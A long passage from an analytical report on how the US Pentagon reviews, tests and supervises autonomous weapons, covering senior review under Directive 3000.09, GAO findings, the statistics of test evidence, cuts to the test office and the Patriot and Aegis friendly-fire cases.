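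These cases give some support to the claim that commanders are wary, but none to the claim that senior review stops weak designs, because all three projects had ended or stalled before the Pentagon created senior review in 2012. Cancellation by itself doesn't indicate caution about autonomy either. In the same period the Army lost two crewed systems, the Crusader howitzer and the Comanche helicopter, largely because of cost and changing priorities. Showing that autonomy made the difference would require evidence that the services dropped autonomous projects more often than comparable crewed ones, or for different reasons, and three well-known examples cannot provide it.

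### Seven years without a senior review

In 2019, seven years after Directive 3000.09 was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet saw two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or the department had waived the review for any that did.

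The first explanation is compatible with a very effective procedure. Suppose an engineer proposes a munition that searches for its own targets. The programme manager learns that it would need senior review, and asks for a version in which an operator selects each target. The prospect of a review has changed the weapon, even though no review took place. Lawyers and auditors often influence decisions in this way, and a count of their formal refusals would badly understate that influence.

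But the same manager could make the same change to avoid scrutiny. For example, the Army could require an operator to select each radar on a screen before the hypothetical Magpie dives. This makes the weapon safer if the operator has a map of civilian radars and time to consult it. If the operator has only a button and two seconds to press it, the Magpie behaves almost as it did before but escapes senior review, and the two versions look alike from outside the programme.

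An outsider can learn almost nothing from a record of zero reviews about whether the approval procedure works, because such a record would be likely whether it works or not.

The Pentagon treated the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) as semi-autonomous because people choose its target before launch, so it did not need senior review. In 2014 its developers declined to explain how the missile selects what to hit, saying that the information was classified. The semi-autonomous label may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the missile does when its intended target is missing and another ship is there.

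Breaking Defense's interviews suggest two further explanations for the lack of reviews. Scharre said the 2012 text required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to approach, so some programmes may have stayed away out of confusion. Horowitz pointed out that the policy does not cover the science and technology stage, which consists of laboratory research and field experiments. When the policy was revised in 2023, the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at that stage. If this is the main explanation, the lack of reviews shows mostly that the weapons were not ready.

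The 2023 revision may have changed both conditions. Scharre thought that it supplied the means to carry out reviews. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, expected it to encourage programme managers, who would now know which requirements they had to meet. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles created a new way around the reviews. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies in enemy territory and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If the dog wandered near a tank formation, it could fight the tanks without any senior official having approved the weapon. His example is extreme, but an exemption for defence becomes very wide once a vehicle operates where almost anything might attack it.

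Officials also became less willing to talk. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon held a briefing for groups linked to the campaign in January 2023. When asked there how it had used the process, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a Pentagon spokeswoman later that year would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Replicator was a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Officials may have refused to comment because weapons had begun to enter review and they wanted to protect them, or because the department had adopted a stricter rule on disclosure. The refusals do not show which, so the 2019 statement should be read as applying only to the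 years up to 2019.

### What Congress is told

Congress has since required the Pentagon to report on one part of the approval process, the granting of waivers. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary of defense must notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. Each notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology and how long the waiver will last. The duty also applies to waivers under any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot end it by reissuing the policy under another number.

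Requiring officials to state a duration is useful because the directive sets no expiry date for waivers. An official who writes "two years" for an urgent need invites the question of why the ordinary review could not have taken place in that time. But 30 days is long enough in a war that a unit may have used the weapon before any legislator hears of the waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary may put details in a classified annex. The law does not require anyone to publish the notices.

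A service can also avoid senior review without a waiver by deciding that a weapon is semi-autonomous or falls under an exemption, and the notices do not cover those decisions. If the committees receive no notices, they will face the same ambiguity as readers of the 2019 statement.

Section 1066 of the authorization act for fiscal year 2025 separately requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 amends that provision so that the reports also cover legal reviews. Committee staff who read the reports could learn whether lawyers attached restrictions to a weapon and whether the senior officials kept those restrictions.

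Some legislators want more than notices. In 2026 a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that in September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. As senior members of the relevant committees, they would be among the first to see evidence that the process was working well, though their concern does not prove that it is failing.

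### Do reviewers get the evidence they ask for?

The GAO study gives an unusual look inside military AI projects, although it did not examine senior review. It looked at Responsible AI, which rests on six tenets that the deputy secretary of defense set out in a 2021 memorandum. The tenets cover matters such as governance, testing and staff training. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, said in a story by the US radio network NPR, carried by KJZZ, that the memorandum shows what the department wants done but is not a formal instruction.

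GAO surveyed officials in ten parts of the department, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The figures below come from NPR, Military Times and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

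| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Organizations that had set up oversight bodies or begun to | 9 of 10 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |
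| Tasks still incomplete in the Responsible AI plan, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

The number of teams that found risks is probably the most reassuring figure in the table, though it sounds alarming. Any weapon or targeting tool carries risks in operational use, and a team that has identified some can address them. It would be more useful to know why the other four teams found none. They may have been working on harmless office software, or at too early a stage, or they may not have looked.

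The answers about requirements are harder to interpret. NPR reports that four officials said their requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that no requirement in those four cases matched the tenets. Contractors build to the requirements, and testers measure against them. If no requirement mentions reliability under jamming, for example, the contractor has little reason to pay for it. But Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, and a team still exploring an idea may not have written detailed requirements.

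Ten projects are also a very small sample. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO warned that its results cannot show how common any problem is across the department. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it could not measure the effect of the Pentagon's 2026 orders to speed up AI adoption.

The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. The council through which the services share advice on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organized it had other priorities, according to Military Times. Officials from four organizations said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the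 council a charter and deal with the staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

These weaknesses affect senior review indirectly, because the 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Responsible AI plan. The officials at the two gates therefore rely partly on methods and tools that the plan was supposed to produce. Because 29 of the plan's 64 tasks are incomplete, these officials may be asking for evidence that programme staff do not yet know how to provide. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the study, cites two survey responses: a complaint from the Air Force that companies reveal too little about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models, and a report from the Marine Corps that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. A reviewer can ask why a model confuses two kinds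 of vehicle, but the service may be unable to answer if the company will not share the training data.

The division's place in the hierarchy raises another doubt. GAO says its job was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, and to streamline regulatory barriers. Since August 2025 its parent office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who promotes new military technology and is also one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development. Emil Michael, who holds that post, told senators in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). One person can promote a technology and judge it honestly, but an independent reviewer would give more assurance.

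Ordinary weapons testing has gaps as well. Another GAO study compared the department's test policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' comments throughout development. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The weapons are still tested, but the evidence tends to arrive late, when a design is expensive to change and a manager has more reason to explain away a bad result. The claim that reviewers demand evidence is therefore largely true on paper, but the available studies suggest that the evidence is patchy.

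### What would show that review changes designs

The most convincing proof would be a design history containing the service's original proposal, the reviewers' written objection, the altered design and test results for both versions. For the Magpie, it might show that the working group objected to one radar type because a civilian airport used a similar signal, that the Army removed that type from the list, and that attacks on civilian emitters in trials then fell from four to none. It would also have to show that the Army had not already planned the change for another reason, such as cost.

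A list of refused weapons would be weaker evidence, because a service might withdraw a bad proposal before anyone could refuse it. Accident rates would help if researchers could compare weapons that had gone through senior review with similar weapons that were exempt. But few weapons have been reviewed and accidents are rare, so the comparison might take decades to produce a result. Interviews with former programme managers could reveal designs that they abandoned for fear of the review. Managers have a reason to exaggerate their own caution, so the interviewer would need dated documents to support their accounts.

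Much of this material is secret, often for good reason. An enemy who learned which decoys fool the Magpie would build those decoys, and one who obtained its list of radar signals would change the signals. Test results, recognition errors and the exact limits on a weapon's behaviour will therefore usually stay classified.

Secrecy is much harder to justify for simple totals. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons have entered senior review, how many were approved, changed or sent back, and how many waivers are in force, without naming a weapon. It released one of these totals in 2019, which was zero, apparently without harm. Congress could ask GAO, whose auditors already examine classified programmes, to use the detailed files to compare a few designs before and after review and publish only whether the reviewers made a difference.

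## What testing can establish before use

Before a weapon is used in war, test results are almost the only evidence of how it behaves. The officials who conduct senior review can read a design and question its engineers. But unless someone has tested the Magpie, the hypothetical radar-hunting munition, near airport radars or good copies of them, the officials have little reason to believe it will leave airport radars alone. Much depends on such trials because, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester when a system acts without human control. An officer who has doubts about a Magpie after launching it, for example, cannot call it back.

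### What the tests measure

Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design. Testers compare the parts, and then the whole weapon, with written requirements, such as how far away the Magpie must detect a radar. The guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, these tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, beyond meeting its specifications.

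The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a system or its parts may not match its performance in operations. For example, software might correctly identify 98 per cent of vehicles in stored photographs but far fewer from a drone shaking in the wind.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests on systems that use AI. Developers train the software on one set of data, adjust it with another and share a third with the testers to check the finished model. Testers also keep an independent set that developers never see, because developers who know the test examples may, even unintentionally, build software that handles only those. The independent set must include examples unlike the training data. Testers measure how often the system performs tasks nobody intended and how well it works when someone deliberately tries to fool it.

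The independent set draws on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, so it probably represents an expected war better than an unexpected one. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability p of making a mistaken attack each time it decides whether to attack. If its trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a mistake, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

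By this rule, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 per cent, and 3,000 put it below 0.1 per cent. The table shows what could happen if 1,000 weapons each made one attack decision and the true failure rate were as high as the trials allow. The last column treats the weapons' mistakes as independent.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Average mistakes among 1,000 weapons | Chance of at least one mistake |
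|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 5% |

These figures are upper limits. A weapon that never fails would produce the same record, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, testers cannot rule out a mistake by a force of 1,000, but they have not shown that one will happen. Ruling it out with much confidence is expensive. If each trial used up a munition with a hypothetical price of $50,000, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million and 60,000 would cost $3 billion.

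With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need roughly 4,700 trials to reach the 0.1 per cent bound that 3,000 trials without a failure would have given them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, points out that earlier methods of its kind assumed tests with no failures. That assumption suits the protection system of a nuclear plant but not AI systems, which do fail in operation.

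An average failure rate also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. A rate of 0.1 per cent might mean one stray attack in every battle of 1,000 decisions. If the mistakes come from a common-mode failure, the same rate might instead mean 999 battles without a mistake and one in which every weapon attacks the wrong thing. Scharre (2016) warned of such mass failures in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. An army can recover much more easily from single stray attacks than from a mass failure.

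### Where combat departs from the test range

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble combat. Suppose testers fly the Magpie 30 times at each of ten sites and record no failures in 300 trials. If the weapon always succeeds or always fails at a given site, the repeat flights add no information. The testers have in effect run ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable true failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

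Unfamiliar conditions can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the Magpie fails in 0.1 per cent of decisions in conditions like those on the range and in 20 per cent of decisions elsewhere, and that one decision in ten takes place elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then about 2.1 per cent, but more trials on the same range would still show a rate of about 0.1 per cent.

An enemy creates unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers spent six days teaching a robot's software to detect approaching Marines, and on the seventh day the Marines tried to reach the robot unseen. All eight succeeded, according to Phil Root, an official at the agency. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, one disguised himself as a fir tree, and two crept up under a moving cardboard box, which a human sentry would have noticed. Someone who can study the software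 can use subtler tricks. In 2017 students at MIT made a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that led a standard image-recognition program to label it a rifle from almost every angle.

Software can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had been good at finding a missile in images taken at a slant. On images taken from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time. It still reported 90 per cent confidence, so an operator who relied on that score would have had no warning of the errors.

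These cases involve older software, and current models would probably do better on all three. But testers cannot infer from better average performance how a model will behave in a setting where nobody has tested it. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook still lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" as a consequence of using AI whose workings testers cannot inspect.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how tuning can make this worse. In their example, a team trains a model on many landscapes but tests it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the model more closely to Europe, until it does badly in tropical terrain that was part of its training. They are arguing for regulation, and their military examples are hypothetical, but brittleness in civilian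 AI is well documented. Measured error rates for current weapons are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far armed forces have solved the problem.

Test ranges have few civilians, and actors who play civilians cannot reproduce everything that real ones do. From the air, a farmer's truck with a water tank bolted to it or a convoy of fleeing families can look like military vehicles. Years of testing did not prevent Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

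Jamming can undermine even the limits a commander has set. If the Magpie loses its satellite signal, it has to estimate its position from its own speed and direction. If that estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, the munition will be 600 metres off after 60 kilometres, which could take it over an airport just outside the search area. Testers can jam a weapon too, but in peacetime they must avoid disrupting nearby aircraft and telephones.

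Software updates create a different problem because test results apply only to the version tested. The Department of Defense manual cautions that retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model, and that compressing a model to fit a weapon's computer can change its performance. At 100 trials a day, repeating 3,000 trials takes a month. If the enemy changes its radar signals every week, the Army must either send out updates with much less testing or leave troops with software that no longer recognizes its targets.

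### Groups of weapons and secret opponents

Trials of single weapons can miss failures that occur only when weapons are used in a group. Suppose twelve Magpies search an area with three military radars and an airport radar that has a similar signal. In every trial of a single Magpie, the munition dived on a military radar because those signals matched its list best. In combat, the first strike prompts the enemy to switch off the other two military radars. The eleven remaining Magpies now detect only the airport radar and may attack it, even though none has malfunctioned and the trial results were accurate.

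The Army could discover this by testing twelve Magpies together, and the manual tells testers to record emergent behaviour. It also requires them to examine how an AI model interacts with the rest of the weapon and with its crew. But testers can't try every combination of weapons. Ten types can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, before anyone varies the terrain, the quantities or the software versions. Testers have to choose a few groups that seem important, and they may leave out a dangerous one because it seemed unimportant.

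Testing against the opponent's automated systems is harder still. Testers can build a stand-in from intelligence reports and captured equipment, but where they lack information, they have to assume how the real system would react. The opponent can also change its software after testing ends. The two sides' real systems may therefore interact for the first time in a crisis.

### What narrows the gap

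Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that no sensible commander would use one everywhere against everything. Limiting a weapon to fewer types of target reduces the number of civilian objects it can confuse with them and makes unfamiliar terrain matter less. Software that recognizes a radar by its signal can do so whether the radar stands in a forest or a desert. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The turtle is a problem for image recognition, whereas the Magpie's designers have to worry about false radar signals. A short target list does not help against a good decoy, which imitates something on the list.

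Limits on area and time make combat more like the test. An officer who confines the Magpie to ten square kilometres for 40 minutes can check for airports beforehand and choose a place that resembles the test range. According to Scharre, the damage an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone can correct it, so a time limit also reduces the harm from a failure nobody foresaw. Engineers can enforce such limits with runtime assurance, in which a small program they can check thoroughly overrides the more complex software if that software goes outside set bounds. But the small program relies on the weapon's position, which may be unavailable under jamming.

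A computer simulation can run a million engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that testers may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they have a realistic simulation in which they can place high confidence, and that strong earlier evidence can also reduce the number of real trials to a feasible level. War is hard to simulate realistically. If programmers have misunderstood how an enemy radar behaves, every simulated engagement involving that radar will contain the same error. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures, which testers can then reproduce on the range, than for proving that none exist.

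In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon write digital twins into its test policies. A digital twin is a computer model of a system that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which called for continuous feedback from the people who use a weapon. MeriTalk reports that the Navy refused that recommendation because it believed its existing policy was sufficient.

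Staged fielding limits how many weapons a hidden flaw can affect. A service first gives a small batch to one unit, so a common-mode failure might affect 20 weapons instead of 1,000. The unit uses them where few civilians live and where someone can check each strike. If the batch performs well, the service issues more and allows harder missions. Staged fielding also produces evidence from real conditions. A hundred combat uses without a failure put an upper limit of only 3 per cent on the failure rate, but a commander may reasonably trust that figure more than a limit of 0.1 per cent from tests on a range in another climate.

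The early stages of deployment are the easiest, and a weapon that works without errors in empty country has not been shown to do so in a city. The enemy can also study the first batch before the rest arrive. An army that is losing a war has a strong reason to skip stages.

Monitoring after release deals with evidence that has gone out of date. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testing must continue while a weapon is in service, and the independent set of test data should grow over time. The Magpie has no radio link and destroys its own sensors when it strikes, so the Army would have to send another aircraft to see what each munition hit. Otherwise staff might count a destroyed airport radar as a success. Monitoring can keep a failure from recurring for months, though it cannot prevent the first occurrence.

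### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

All these methods depend on people who can judge whether a test was realistic. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does much of that work. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee the services' tests independently. By law it approves test plans and reports results for programmes that exceed $525 million in research and development or $3 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). A programme for a cheap autonomous drone could fall below both thresholds, although the director can choose to add it.

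In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. According to Military Times, anonymous sources familiar with the decision gave Defense News another reason: the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence programme, and senior leaders feared this would cause delay and extra cost.

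The office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the total had recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that posts for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 to 3 and then rose to 9, while those for land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had merged or ended, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

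Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Breaking Defense reports that the gaps in expertise include electronic warfare, which covers jamming and decoys. The staff also worried that the services could avoid some tests by buying weapons through a fast-track route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that this route lies outside the office's formal mandate.

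GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and its warnings concern a risk rather than a particular faulty weapon. The services still run their own operational tests. But the cuts came at a bad time for testing autonomous weapons. DOT&E had issued the manual on testing AI less than six months earlier and still has to add procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027.

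Outsiders also have less information about weapons testing, because the office has removed its annual reports from public view. Two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation in August 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official had said that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a plausible reason to withhold new reports but a weaker one for withdrawing old ones, which had been online for years and which any serious adversary has probably already copied.

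## How crews supervise automated weapons, and where supervision fails

Tests miss some failures, so armed forces often have a crew watch an automated weapon and stop it if necessary. Directive 3000.09 relies on this arrangement when it exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review. How much harm a crew can prevent depends on how quickly it acts and whether it can tell that the weapon is wrong.

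### The time between a fault and a stop

To stop a faulty weapon, a crew has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and send a command. The command then has to take effect. Suppose an air-defence battery begins firing at friendly aircraft. The crew may first learn of it from a pilot over the radio. Someone has to work out whether the battery fired at that pilot, and an officer has to decide whether to cease fire while enemy missiles may still be on their way. Even after an operator sends the correct command, interceptors already in the air fly on unless the crew can abort them.

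The harm depends on this delay and, as Scharre adds, on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how many identical weapons are in use. Leaving ammunition aside, the relationship is a simple product:

attacks before the stop = attack rate × total delay × number of units that share the flaw

One battery that attacks every 10 seconds makes six attacks during a 60-second delay. If 200 identical drones share a flaw and each attacks at that rate, they make 1,200 attacks in the same time.

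| Total delay | Attacks by one battery | Attacks by 200 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 200 |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 6,000 |

These figures assume that every unit encounters the conditions that trigger the flaw and has enough ammunition. A loitering munition can strike only once, so 200 of them could make at most 200 mistaken attacks, however long the delay.

The crew would have to complete all five steps in a twentieth of a second to limit the 200 drones to a single mistaken attack. Training cannot make a crew that fast, but a commander can reduce the other two factors, the number of drones and how often each one attacks. If the unit sends out ten drones at a time, and software limits each to one attack a minute, a 60-second delay allows ten mistaken attacks instead of 1,200.

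However well trained a crew is, it will often miss the first mistake, because that mistake may be the first sign of the fault. Supervision is therefore better at preventing a repeat than at preventing the first mistake. Scharre describes one case, however, in which a crew member stopped an attack just in time. In April 1999 an American F-15E was attacking a suspected Serbian radar with a weapon that one of the crew steered by video. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field. He reacted in about nine seconds, but he had only one weapon to watch, a live picture of the target and his hands already on the controls. The crew of an automated battery may have none of these advantages.

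### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He explains that commanders would have accepted a very high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where aircraft are easier to misidentify, and crews were initially instructed not to use the automatic mode.

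In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for operators to handle each shot. After the war the Army was confident in the automation, and it then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but the Army did not act on it.

The first shootdown came in March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system, through which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query, should have exposed the error but did not. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so the operator was the last safeguard. The operator accepted the classification and authorized the shot, which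 the rules allowed in self-defence. The missile killed both crew members.

An Army investigation later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A human formally approved the attack, but this added no protection because the operator relied on the same classification the machine used.

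After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a false ballistic missile track to appear on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

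The interceptor flew towards the false missile and switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It hit the jet and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit. Standby mode was meant to give the crew a chance to reconsider, but it had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what that meant.

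An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. That training concentrated on routine drills. According to *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated as a result.

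### What investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found three weaknesses behind these incidents. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other air-defence systems, so a crew could have little to rely on but its own radar. Finally, crews operated Patriot in a way that suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

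With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even very accurate software produces alarms that a crew should doubt. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong almost half the time.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Measured against all friendly flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. An officer about to authorize a shot needs the first figure, though the second may matter to pilots deciding whether it is safe to fly.

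The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Removing the automation altogether would have exposed troops to the missiles.

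After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because there is often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against an attack.

The Army also added oversight to the engagement process and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they were truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned the Army before the shootdowns and may be inclined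 to see them as proof that he was right, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that crews had been trained to trust the software.

The crews did limit the number of failures. Scharre argues that a Patriot with nobody able to stop it could have shot down far more aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred. Soon after that loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot protected himself by firing at the battery, which destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

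### Preset rules on Aegis ships

Aegis is the US Navy's system for linking a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Its crews can set in advance how much the computer may do by writing rules, called doctrine statements. These combine conditions such as a contact's speed, altitude, course, distance and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Rules might tell the system to alert the crew to one kind of contact, recommend a shot at another and fire automatically at a third.

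A captain far out at sea might set rules that allow automatic fire at anything flying low and fast towards the ship that gives no friendly reply. Near a busy airport, the same ship might require a person to approve every shot. The captain, or an officer with the captain's authority, approves the rules, and the crew can test them in simulated attacks before using them. A separate firing-inhibit control lets the crew block missile launches whatever the software recommends.

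Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Preset doctrine lets an Aegis captain make part of the decision hours before an attack, when officers have time to argue about it, and gives the crew a clearer idea of what the system will do. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare the two systems. They cite the services' different approaches to doctrine and training as an important reason similar technology can carry different risks.

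The comparison has limits because the services also work in different conditions. Patriot crews in 2003 faced thousands of friendly flights during an invasion, while a warship often has fewer aircraft nearby and usually has better sensors and more people to interpret the data. Aegis crews might have made similar mistakes in the Patriot crews' place. Two failures in crowded waters better show what the Navy's approach can and cannot prevent.

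### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and warned it by radio, mostly on a military frequency that its pilots could not hear. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser's captain authorized the firing of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

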